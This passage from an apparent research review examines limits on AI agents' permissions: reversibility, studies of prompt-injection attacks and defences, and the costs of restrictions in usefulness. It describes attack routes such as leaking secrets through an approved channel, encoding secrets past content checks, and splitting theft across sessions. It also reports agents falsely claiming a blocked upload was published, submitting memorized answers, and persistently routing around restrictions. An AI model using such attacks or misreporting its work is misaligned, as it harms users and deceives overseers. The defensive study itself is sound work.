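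Suppose an agent edits a file and a colleague then edits the agent's version. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removes both edits, but the user wants to remove only the agent's. A method that compared the current file with the saved copy and the agent's version removed only the agent's edit in all four cases. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

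The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table erased that row. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the start and the end would have counted this as a perfect recovery. In Git, a command meant to undo the agent's latest saved change instead removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

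The condition about outsiders would cover these cases if it were read strictly enough to count the colleague as an outsider, but then an edit to a shared file would stop being R1 as soon as a colleague opened it. A more practical rule is to restore the file automatically only if nobody has changed it since the edit, and otherwise to ask.

### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions in real use. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service its customers use to build their own products on Claude. Claude labelled each call based on the surrounding instructions and conversation.

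Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, made 80% of the calls. In 73% of the calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way. This share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where approving every step is less practical.

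For an agent that makes 500 calls a day, 0.8% means an average of four irreversible actions a day. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − 0.992^500 ≈ 98%

Over 250 working days, the agent would take about 1,000 irreversible actions. If one in a hundred were a mistake, it would make about ten permanent mistakes a year. If people were involved in irreversible actions as often as in other actions, the agent would take about one a day with nobody involved, though companies may well supervise irreversible actions more closely.

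These figures depend heavily on Claude's labels. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, but they checked the method on internal data where they could. Those checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Because irreversible actions are rare, small labelling errors can also change their estimated number a lot. If Claude missed half of the irreversible calls, the agent in the example would actually make eight a day. If it wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, the true number would be about two.

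Anthropic also judged each call separately, so the study could miss harm that builds up over several calls. Some calls may have been simulated as part of a test. But a customer may have someone check an agent's work later, which Anthropic could not see.

The average probably describes few real agents. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit files all day without doing anything permanent. An agent that answers 200 customer emails a day takes 200 irreversible actions. The number also depends on which tools an agent uses. If it used every tool in Waghmare and Sufi's registry equally often, and every R4 tool for its worst purpose, more than 100 of its 500 calls would be irreversible instead of four.

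### A secret that has got out

If the assistant emails a password to a stranger, deleting the message from the sent folder does not remove the stranger's copy. The company can change the password, which makes that copy useless unless the stranger has already used it. This kind of compensation works only for secrets that the company can replace, so it would not help if the assistant had emailed someone's medical history.

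Waghmare and Sufi class any intended disclosure to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message. But if an action sends a notice only as a side effect, as when moving a meeting automatically notifies its guests, they classify it by how easily someone can move the meeting back. This is reasonable, but less so when the notice includes a sensitive meeting title, such as "Redundancies in the sales team".

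Leaks made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined. A reversibility rule can do little about a leak except require approval beforehand, so the protection has to come from limits on permissions.

### Small steps that add up

In mathematics, a series of reversible steps is always reversible as a whole. If each step a_i has an inverse, one can undo them all by starting with the last:

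(a_n ∘ … ∘ a_2 ∘ a_1)⁻¹ = a_1⁻¹ ∘ a_2⁻¹ ∘ … ∘ a_n⁻¹

An agent's actions can be undone only while the records of every step still exist and nobody has acted on the results. Suppose an assistant tidies its user's private notes each day, shortening them by 1%, and the system keeps old versions for 30 days. Each edit can be undone (R1) when the assistant makes it. But after 90 days the notes have lost about 60% of their text, and the oldest saved version has already lost about 45%.

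A limit on the total change would catch this earlier. Cordon does something similar within a single task. It stopped a clean-up that would have deleted an unusually large number of files, even though the agent was allowed to work in that folder. But it treats each task separately, so it would not add up 90 days of small edits. The user would need to compare the notes with a fixed copy from the first day, not with yesterday's version.

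### Harm that nobody notices in time

A saved copy helps only if someone realizes they need it. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, users noticed at once in 83% of cases, later in 10% and never in 8%. The unnoticed cases mostly involved silent theft of passwords and keys. Public reports probably understate both delays and failures to notice, because people cannot report harm they have not discovered. Users also could not rely on the agent to alert them, since it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that describe its reaction.

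More users now supervise agents by watching and stepping in, so the delay before they step in matters. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let it act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Interrupting an agent can prevent its next mistake, but helps with the previous one only if someone can still undo that mistake.

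Suppose messages the assistant deletes stay in the bin for 30 days, and its user checks for missing ones at the end of each quarter. If the assistant's mistakes are spread evenly over the 90 days, only a third of the wrongly deleted messages will still be in the bin. Keeping deleted messages for 90 days would save the rest, but the company would hold three times as much deleted mail, including messages that someone had good reason to delete, and an intruder could read all of it.

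## How much risk the restrictions remove

Suppose a company limits its office assistant to one payment a day of at most $500. Testers then repeat their earlier attacks, which each plant an instruction to pay a stranger $300. The attack success rate stays the same, but the most the company can lose in a day falls from its whole balance, say $1 million, to $500. A second company with the same balance instead installs a filter that recognizes most planted instructions, and its attack success rate falls from 40% to 4%. It can still lose $1 million in a day, because an attack that gets past the filter can empty the account.

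A claim that a restriction "reduces risk" may refer to any of three quantities:

- The attack success rate is how often a known attack works.
- Harm under full compromise is how much damage remains possible if the model does whatever an attacker wants.
- Realized loss is what organizations actually lose, which also depends on how often anyone attacks them and how soon they notice.

Restrictions are meant to limit the worst an agent could do, so they should be judged by how much harm it could do if an attacker fully controlled it. An attack success rate also depends on how well the model itself resists attacks, so it can change when attackers reword their text or the developer switches models, even if the restrictions stay the same. Actual losses matter most, but a year without them may only mean that nobody attacked.

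Few studies report severity separately from frequency. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) pairs the attack success rate with a "blast radius", which rates how far an attack's effects spread on a five-level scale. One level covers effects that spread through the agent's sandbox but not to the host machine. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the worst outcomes in its tests scored more than twice the average on its risk measure.

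### Choosing a harmful action and carrying it out

An attack succeeds only if the model chooses a harmful action and that action then takes effect. Permissions affect only the second step. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the two steps separately. A model read planted text and chose its next tool call. The test software saved that call and submitted it unchanged under broad permissions and under three systems that limited permissions to the task.

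Five small open models chose 2,054 calls outside their tasks. With broad permissions, 1,649 of these calls took effect, and with limited permissions, none did. The other 405 failed even with broad permissions, so counting all 2,054 as prevented harm would overstate the limits' effect. Hagverdiyev wrote each task's permissions by hand, so the result shows that the software enforced those permissions, not that a company would write equally good ones. In an earlier trial, the limits allowed an agent to pay a legitimate bill twice.

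The measured reduction in risk also depends on how attacks are scored. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful if the agent attempts the malicious calls, even when an enforcement point blocks them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-4o agent through the suite's 949 attacked cases five times. Their system checks what the user requested and where each call's data came from. It cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9% by AgentDojo's scoring, and to 0.2% when they excluded attacks whose calls had all been blocked. The remaining successes involved the agent's final written answer, which the system did not check.

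### Real tools without enforcement

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when nothing outside them checks their actions. They connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud services, databases, email and files. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, and gave each malicious request a plausible reason. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 each faced 500 attacks in each of two agent designs.

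Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agent chose each step after seeing the last result, and 79.05% of the time when it first wrote a complete plan. The plan was only a guide, so the agent could depart from it when it read a planted instruction. Planning lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5 from 90.2% to 71.2%, but the rate for DeepSeek-V3 was slightly higher with a plan, at 87.8% compared with 85.8%.

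These results are a strong reason not to rely on a model's judgement about its own permissions. They do not show how much harm restrictions would prevent, because Zhang and colleagues tested no defences. The averages also count a mislabelled task the same as a deleted database. In most tests, attacks that tampered with a user's workspace had the highest success rate, though they usually did less damage than other attacks.

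### Inserting the malicious call directly

In the main security test in *Bounded Agents*, Xabier Muruaga kept the model's own resistance to attacks from affecting the result. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 began an AgentDojo task normally. After its first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call as if the model had chosen it. The attack could fail only if the restrictions blocked it or if the simulated world was not in the state the attack required.

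An enforcement point records which types of action the agent has used in a session, such as "read", "write" and "send outside", and blocks any call that would complete a forbidden combination. It also compares each call with a task description that the agent cannot change, and requires approval for high-impact actions.

| Attacker's aim | Success without restrictions | Success with restrictions |
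|---|---|---|
| Stealing data or money | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 609 attacks, 18 (about 3%) still succeeded. In 14 of these, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task. Twelve created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment. Both actions count as "write", so the enforcement point could not distinguish the attacker's call from a legitimate one when the task also required writing. The other four attacks could delete files because the list of forbidden combinations did not include reading and then deleting.

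Adding the missing combination would stop those four deletions but also block some legitimate clean-ups. The overlap between types is harder to fix and requires finer categories or checks on each call's arguments, such as who is invited to the event.

Although the average success rate was 3%, attacks that created a calendar event succeeded in 12 of 40 cases (30%), and an attacker who knew this would choose them. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, reports a more extreme example. An allow-list blocked the tool for changing network settings, but attacks aimed at reading sensitive information succeeded every time, as they did with no defence.

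Muruaga also tested the restrictions on recorded cases from InjecAgent. They blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attempts to do direct harm, mostly because a single permitted action was enough. When he removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts to steal data succeeded. An attacker could also read a document in one session and send it in the next, because the enforcement point keeps no record between sessions.

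The test comes closer to measuring harm under full compromise than an ordinary attack success rate does, but 3% is not an upper limit. The inserted calls came from AgentDojo's list of attacks and always arrived after the first legitimate step. A fully compromised model could make many calls, choose their timing and try any permitted action. To find the worst case, a tester would have to search every permitted sequence of actions, as Baheri and Wei's calculation does for small simulated systems.

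In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the restrictions also reduced task completion under attack. It fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the software refused those actions outright.

### A secret sent to an approved address

Restrictions can fail in combination even when each one works as intended. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a coding agent that has to upload a status report to an approved service. A guard checks each tool call before it runs, and a sandbox blocks the network. The sandbox also blocks the upload, so a mediator outside the sandbox sends any request the guard has approved.

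In the permitted-channel attack, the agent receives a planted instruction to include a secret in a message to the approved service. The guard checks that the destination is on its list but doesn't check the content, so the mediator delivers the secret.

They tested five arrangements, first on 11 tasks and then on a larger set of 30, running each task twice:

| Arrangement | Harmful attack runs, first set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Legitimate runs completed, first set | Legitimate runs completed, larger set |
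|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a content check | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate upload. The mediator restored the uploads, but it also made it possible for secrets to leak again. The content check blocked any message containing a complete line from a file of secrets. It worked on the first set, but in the larger set the agent sent a secret value without the label that preceded it in the file, so no complete line matched. Both failures came from the same task.

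A later experiment allowed only one fixed public message. The first version of the rule blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter "n" where the rule expected a line break. A version that accepted either form let both uploads through and still blocked both attacks. Such a strict rule suits a standard status report, but not an email that the agent has to compose.

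### Harm that the measurements missed

Singh and Srinivasa checked which messages had arrived and which files had changed, instead of relying on the guard's log. Their detector still missed three leaks in a separate experiment because the agent had encoded the secret as a different string of characters. After decoding the messages, they counted four harmful runs out of six with the guard alone, up from their initial count of two.

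In another experiment, the guard used a language model as a judge. In 12 of the 80 runs the judge returned no verdict, apparently because it used up its output allowance while reasoning. The software blocked the calls by default, and Singh and Srinivasa did not score those runs. With the guard alone, four of the eight scored attacks did harm. If the four unscored attacks had also done harm, the total would be eight of 12.

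Some of the zero success counts don't show that the restrictions worked. One planted instruction to change a protected file never succeeded even without restrictions, so its failure with them isn't evidence that they helped. The agents' own accounts were also unreliable. In all four runs where the first version of the fixed-message rule blocked an upload, the agent claimed to have published the report.

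All these experiments were small. They used one model in the agent and attacks that did not adapt to the defences. They show that this combination can fail, but not how often it would fail elsewhere.

### Why the failure rates of layers do not simply multiply

Nested containers can fail together, and so can a guard and a sandbox, so multiplying their failure rates may understate the risk. The correct formula is

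P(both miss) = P(guard misses) × P(sandbox misses | guard misses)

The last term is the chance that the sandbox misses an attack that the guard has missed. It may be much higher than the sandbox's overall miss rate, because a determined attacker will look for attacks that get past both.

On the larger set of tasks in the case study, the guard's failure rate was six in 36 and the sandbox's was zero. Multiplying these rates would predict no harm from the combination, but four runs with the mediator were harmful because it sent data along a route that the sandbox did not cover. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system as a company would use it, including any part added to make it useful again.

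### What zero successes in 949 attacks means

When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with GPT-5.4, none of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.3%. At a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^949, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.32%. For n attacks without a success, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

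A rate of 0.3% can still be dangerous. If an attacker could make 1,000 independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%

However, the attacks in a test suite are not fully independent. The 949 cases combine 97 user tasks with a few dozen attackers' goals, so one weakness could affect many cases. If all attacks on the same task had the same result, the suite would provide only 97 independent tests, and the upper limit would be about 3%. Repeating a test has the same problem. Hagverdiyev recorded more than 6,000 decisions, but from only 128 scenarios.

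Results from small tests are much more uncertain. For tests with no harmful runs, Singh and Srinivasa calculate upper limits on the rate of harmful runs of about 8% after 36 runs, 19% after 14 and 78% after two. These limits treat repeated runs of the same task as independent, so they may be too low.

Whatever the sample size, the limit applies only to the tested model and to attacks like those in the test. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used the same policy with GPT-4o, and 5.1% of the attacks succeeded. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, found a much larger difference between types of attack. Their safety system, which combines fixed rules with a language model, caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a suite about people using agents for crimes and other abuse, but it blocked only four of 27 AgentDojo attacks (14.8%, with a 95% interval from 5.9% to 32.5%).

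### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed texts, but a determined attacker can see what fails and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with automated searches and human testers. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that relied on special prompts, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95% with the new ones.

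*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap, with attack success rates of up to 50% for defences that had done well against fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter reduced the success of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but attacks generated for the test succeeded against the same filter in 8.2% of cases.

These results mostly concern defences that try to recognize an attack or train the model to resist it. Limits on permissions should hold up better, because they do not depend on how an attack is worded. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for enforcing limits outside the model. In its tests, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against an adaptive attacker, while a filter written in ordinary code let no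 secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

But an adaptive attacker can search for a harmful use of a permitted action. The agent that sent a secret value without its label got past ordinary code this way, even though that attack was not adaptive. Muruaga used full knowledge of his own system to design 23 attacks, including the theft split between two sessions. Outsiders with more time and different ideas would probably find others.

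### Why results on older models overstate the benefit

A restriction cannot prevent more successful attacks than would have occurred without it. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests with GPT-4o, nearly half of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without a defence, so AgentCap could lower the success rate by about 40 percentage points. *GRAD* (2026) reports that one of 70 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using DeepSeek Flash, so even a perfect restriction could have lowered that rate by only 1.4 points.

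In *aiAuthZ* (2026), no attacks succeeded against two 2026 models in 20 cases each without a defence, so the system's allow-list had nothing to improve. *Jev-Guard* (2026) also found no successful attacks without its guard, and concludes that this result cannot support any claim about the safety the guard adds. A company that uses a newer model should therefore not expect the 40-point improvement that researchers measured with GPT-4o.

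Newer models still follow some planted instructions, as GPT-5.4 did in the AgentCap tests. The models in *aiAuthZ* attempted seven of the attackers' tool calls, and the enforcement point blocked all seven. *Bounded Agents* cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models complied, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

A low undefended attack success rate also doesn't reduce the harm a fully compromised agent can do. A $500 payment limit caps the loss at $500 whether the model obeys one planted instruction in two or one in 1,000. With a more resistant model, the limit will be needed less often, and more of its value will come from protecting against rare failures and untested attacks.

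### Losses in real use

None of these studies measured an organization's losses before and after it restricted its agents. *Bounded Agents* has no data from real deployments, and the other experiments used test tasks, invented secrets or simulated accounts. The studies therefore provide no direct estimate of how much money or data the restrictions save.

Attack success rates cannot fill this gap. For attacks of a given type, the expected loss per year is

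attempts per year × probability of success × average loss per success

The tests estimate only the middle term, and only for attacks the testers chose. A company whose assistant reads mail from thousands of strangers will face more attempted attacks than one whose assistant reads only internal mail. The formula also leaves out mistakes that happen without an attacker, such as deleting the wrong files.

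Public incidents show that losses occur, but not how often. Zhang and Jiang describe an agent at Meta that made an unauthorized post on an internal forum in March 2026 and exposed operational data for two hours. Estimating a rate from such reports would require knowing how many agents were in use, what permissions they had and how many incidents nobody reported.

A before-and-after study would also need many organizations. Suppose one company in 50 has a serious incident each year, and restrictions halve that rate. We would then expect about 20 incidents among 1,000 companies without restrictions and 10 among 1,000 companies with them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The companies would probably also change models and monitoring during the year, so researchers would have to assign the restrictions at random, or introduce them at different times, to isolate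 their effect.

A company could count blocked tool calls, which are much more common than serious incidents, but blocking a call does not always prevent a loss. The call may have been legitimate, or it might have failed anyway, as 405 did in Hagverdiyev's experiment.

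## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

An enforcement point blocks some legitimate calls, and each time it does, the agent is less useful to the user. Suppose a company lets its office assistant write only to one folder, and a user asks it to correct a price list in another. The assistant can't do this if the correction has to go into the original file. If a corrected copy would do, the assistant has to work out that it can save one in its own folder, and it uses extra computation on failed attempts. If the company instead lets the assistant request access, the user has to stop and consider whether to grant it.

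A company needs to measure these four drawbacks separately, because reducing one can increase another. For example, an agent that stops at the first refusal uses little computation but completes fewer tasks. If it instead asks its user about every obstacle, it completes more tasks but takes up more of the user's time.

### Twelve coding agents under three policies

The most detailed measurements come from Boundary-Bench, software that adds security restrictions to an existing test suite. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, applied it to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a suite of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. They tested 12 coding agents, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it. Every agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

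- **Open:** The agent has administrator rights and can connect to any website.
- **Ordinary user:** The agent loses its administrator rights, but the policy adds no limits on files or websites.
- **Strict:** The agent is an ordinary user, can write only to its working folders and a few temporary ones, and can connect only to a fixed list of 205 internet domains.

The operating system enforces the policies, and nobody tells the agent about them. It discovers a limit only when a command returns an error.

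Under the strict policy, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The loss of success ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the rise in cost from 16% to 167%. The table shows four of the agents, with the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks:

| Model | Success, open → strict | Cost, open → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 |
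| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 |

Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. Average success across the 12 agents fell from 73.7% to 61.4% under the ordinary-user policy and to 59.4% under the strict one. The small further drop does not prove that limits on files and websites would have little effect on their own, because they may block tasks that had already failed without administrator rights.

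Only seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict policy. Six required the agent to write to a protected system folder, for example to install a program in a particular place. The seventh required a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the list of permitted domains. Without these seven tasks, the average loss falls by about half, from 14.3 points to 7.4.

The other half of the loss came from tasks that the agents could still have completed. For 50 of the remaining 82 tasks, the suite's own solution worked unchanged under the strict policy. For the other 32, Davidovich and colleagues had to write new solutions that obeyed it. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on those 32 tasks and from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50, though the smaller drop could be chance. Before deploying an agent, a company can replay known solutions to typical tasks under a proposed policy. The agent is likely to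 have trouble where those solutions break.

### What the agents did when blocked

The agents rarely gave up on the 82 possible tasks. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

Some of the time went on repeated connection attempts. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 blocked connections, and one run had 171. The agent didn't choose to make all of these attempts, since package installers often retry failed downloads automatically.

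Agents also built workarounds. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strict policy and read all 200 records. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, and almost all of the increase came from workarounds, such as compiling missing tools from source code or finding substitute data. On one task, the agent still succeeded 84% of the time, but on the other its success rate fell from 90% to 29%. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

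Wrong solutions may be worse for a user than timeouts because they look like finished work. In 13 runs of the task that required the Hugging Face file, the agent submitted the correct number even though the policy prevented it from getting the data. It may have memorized the number in training. The suite's checker passed these runs because it checked only the number, and a busy user might also have accepted the answer.

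A few checkers made the opposite mistake and failed runs that had succeeded. One task required a working copy of the database program SQLite, which many agents built in their own folder because they could not write to the system folders. The checker looked only in the system folders, so it marked every run as failed. After Davidovich and colleagues corrected it, 80.6% of the runs passed. The headline figures use the original checkers, so they slightly overstate the loss in usefulness.

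### The price of persistence

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least and its cost rose by far the most, probably because it is persistent. An agent that keeps looking for another route will find one more often, but searching adds to the cost whether or not a route exists.

The seven impossible tasks support this explanation. The cost of running Grok on them rose from $1.28 per pass under the open policy to $47.85 under the strict one, which accounted for about 60% of its total cost increase. On the other 82 tasks, its cost rose by 68% and its success rate fell by only 2.4 points. Much of the 167% increase therefore came from Grok continuing to work on tasks it couldn't complete. An error message stating that no permitted route existed would save money, but an operating system that refuses one command can't determine whether another route would be permitted.

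A larger increase in spending does not always preserve more success. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell by 9.7 points, slightly more than Grok's, while its cost rose by only 29%. The software around the model also matters. When Davidovich and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 in OpenAI's Codex software instead of its maker's own, the strict policy reduced its success rate by 13.9 points and doubled its cost. Each task was run only three times, so small differences between agents may be due to chance. The study did not test whether the restrictions stopped attacks.

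### Computation on every task

Davidovich and colleagues cite a figure of 2.8 times as many tokens for CaMeL, which plans before it reads untrusted data. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and developers usually pay by the token. In Boundary-Bench, successful runs under the strict policy used 26% more tokens than the same agent's successful unrestricted runs on the same tasks.

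The two figures come from different tasks, so their ratio means little. CaMeL changes how the agent handles every request, including requests that no security rule would have affected, whereas a limit in the operating system adds almost no overhead until the agent runs into it. In Boundary-Bench, successful runs used 70% more tokens on the 32 tasks whose usual solution no longer worked, with no measurable increase on the 50 unaffected tasks.

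Even CaMeL's overhead can be small in dollar terms. If a task normally uses 50 cents' worth of tokens, using 2.8 times as many raises the cost to $1.40. The extra 90 cents hardly matters for a task worth $20, but it would make a task worth $1 unprofitable.

### Policies written before the agent sees any data

Writing a separate policy for every request would take people too long, so several systems have a language model do it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Google. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", Sapien's policy can require the agent to read the invoices first, then pay only Acme and only the invoiced amount.

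As in Shavit's audit, the model writes the policy before the agent reads any data, so it has to guess what the data will look like. Tiffany and colleagues found three common mistakes that made policies too tight:

- A rule expected the wrong format or value. In one case it required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".
- A rule took the request too literally. A user asked to update a "standing order" for rent, and an AI check rejected the change because the bank's records stored it as a one-time payment.
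- The policy left out a tool that the agent needed for reading information.

Overall, these mistakes made agents only slightly less useful. On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, agents using Sapien completed between one and five fewer than agents without a policy, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, a suite of 108 longer tasks that use applications such as GitHub and Notion, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's.

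Agents recovered from refusals much more easily on Toolathlon's longer tasks than on AgentDojo's. On Toolathlon, they got past 84% of the refusals within one retry, helped by an error message that named the broken rule. On AgentDojo, they made a permitted call after only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. Most of those refusals blocked the step that would have completed the task, such as changing the amount of a scheduled payment, and there was no other way to do it.

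A simple list of permitted tools can interfere more than such detailed rules, because the model that writes the list has to permit a tool for every purpose or withhold it completely. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model withheld the tool for sending mail as too risky, so the agent failed when it needed to send a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the to-do list to write that part of the policy, and then permitted an email only to the list's sender.

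Sapien's detailed rules also gave better protection than lists of permitted tools. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then searched for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This comes close to measuring the harm a fully compromised agent could do, although their search could have missed some sequences. On Toolathlon, Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for the lists.

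Sapien's main drawback is that it slows tasks down. Writing a policy took 148 seconds on average for a Toolathlon task, and the whole task took 679 seconds instead of 548. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds, which was most of the total time. A user might accept that delay for an hour of research but not for a question about tomorrow's meetings.

### Two layers with different rules

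Layers of protection can block legitimate work because their rules do not match. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a system in which a policy gate approves each action before a separate program runs it inside a sandbox. The initial count was 11 refusals in 54 ordinary tasks (20.4%). Jing reviewed each refusal and traced five to an error in his simulation of the sandbox, which had treated read-only commands as writes. The other six refusals (11.1%) were real. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

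The gate refused none of the 54 tasks. Its list of permitted places included the workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the folder where the session had started, so the gate could approve a task that the sandbox then blocked.

A company could avoid this mismatch by generating the sandbox's and the gate's rules from one list and checking them against each other whenever someone changes either. If the temporary folder is safe, allowing it in the sandbox unblocks the tasks. Removing it from the gate's list would leave them blocked, but the agent would learn about the limit before it started work.

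### Asking a person

Restrictions often let the agent go ahead if a person agrees. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

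The participants used one of three designs:

- In the approval group, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- In the automated group, an AI model approved eight of the actions, and 44 people decided the other ten. These ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- In the rules group, 35 people set four standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

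Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group. The group using standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points), even though people can think about rules calmly in advance.

Of the group's 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision until an action came up. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked all the overreach and none of the required actions. Their choice was understandable, because they did not know in advance which actions would come up.

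The rules group approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the approval group. Part of this gap could come from selection, because a "never" rule removed actions that its author would probably have refused. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because 60.4% of all overreaching actions still ran in the rules group even when actions blocked by "never" are counted as refusals. People may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions, though Yan did not test this.

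The rules also saved little time. They reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11, but when Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the total was 129 seconds, compared with 142 without them. That difference could be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over a longer period, since people write the rules only once.

The study has some weaknesses. Nobody's own money or messages were at stake, and Yan recruited more than half of the rules group after the original random assignment had ended. The result was similar, at 25.0 points, when he used only the people from the original assignment. A finer set of rules, such as "allow purchases under $20", might have led fewer people to choose "ask".

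Requiring approval for every action was not very safe either. People in the approval group let through an average of 2.8 of the seven overreaching actions, or about 40%. Each session had only 18 decisions, while someone who supervises an agent at work may face hundreds.

### How friction widens permissions

When people have to approve many harmless actions, they pay less attention to each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running any command or changing any file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to gu-log (2026).

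Many users respond by stopping the agent from asking for permission. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions. Some developers turn off permission checks completely because they otherwise can't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The built-in sandbox is safer, but someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

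A strict policy can leave an agent with more access than a moderate one would. Suppose a company's rules make an office assistant ask its user for permission 50 times a day. After a week, the user clicks "Always allow" for the mail tool to stop the requests, and the assistant can now email anyone. If the rules had let it email colleagues without asking, the user might have kept the requirement to ask before emailing outsiders.

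*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study of 16 people. Thirteen said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The researchers then offered narrower choices, such as always allowing the agent to read files in one folder. Participants chose these scoped permissions in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the usual "Always Allow", which covers everything a tool can do. A narrow permission still reduces the number of prompts, but the agent has to ask again before doing anything outside that permission.

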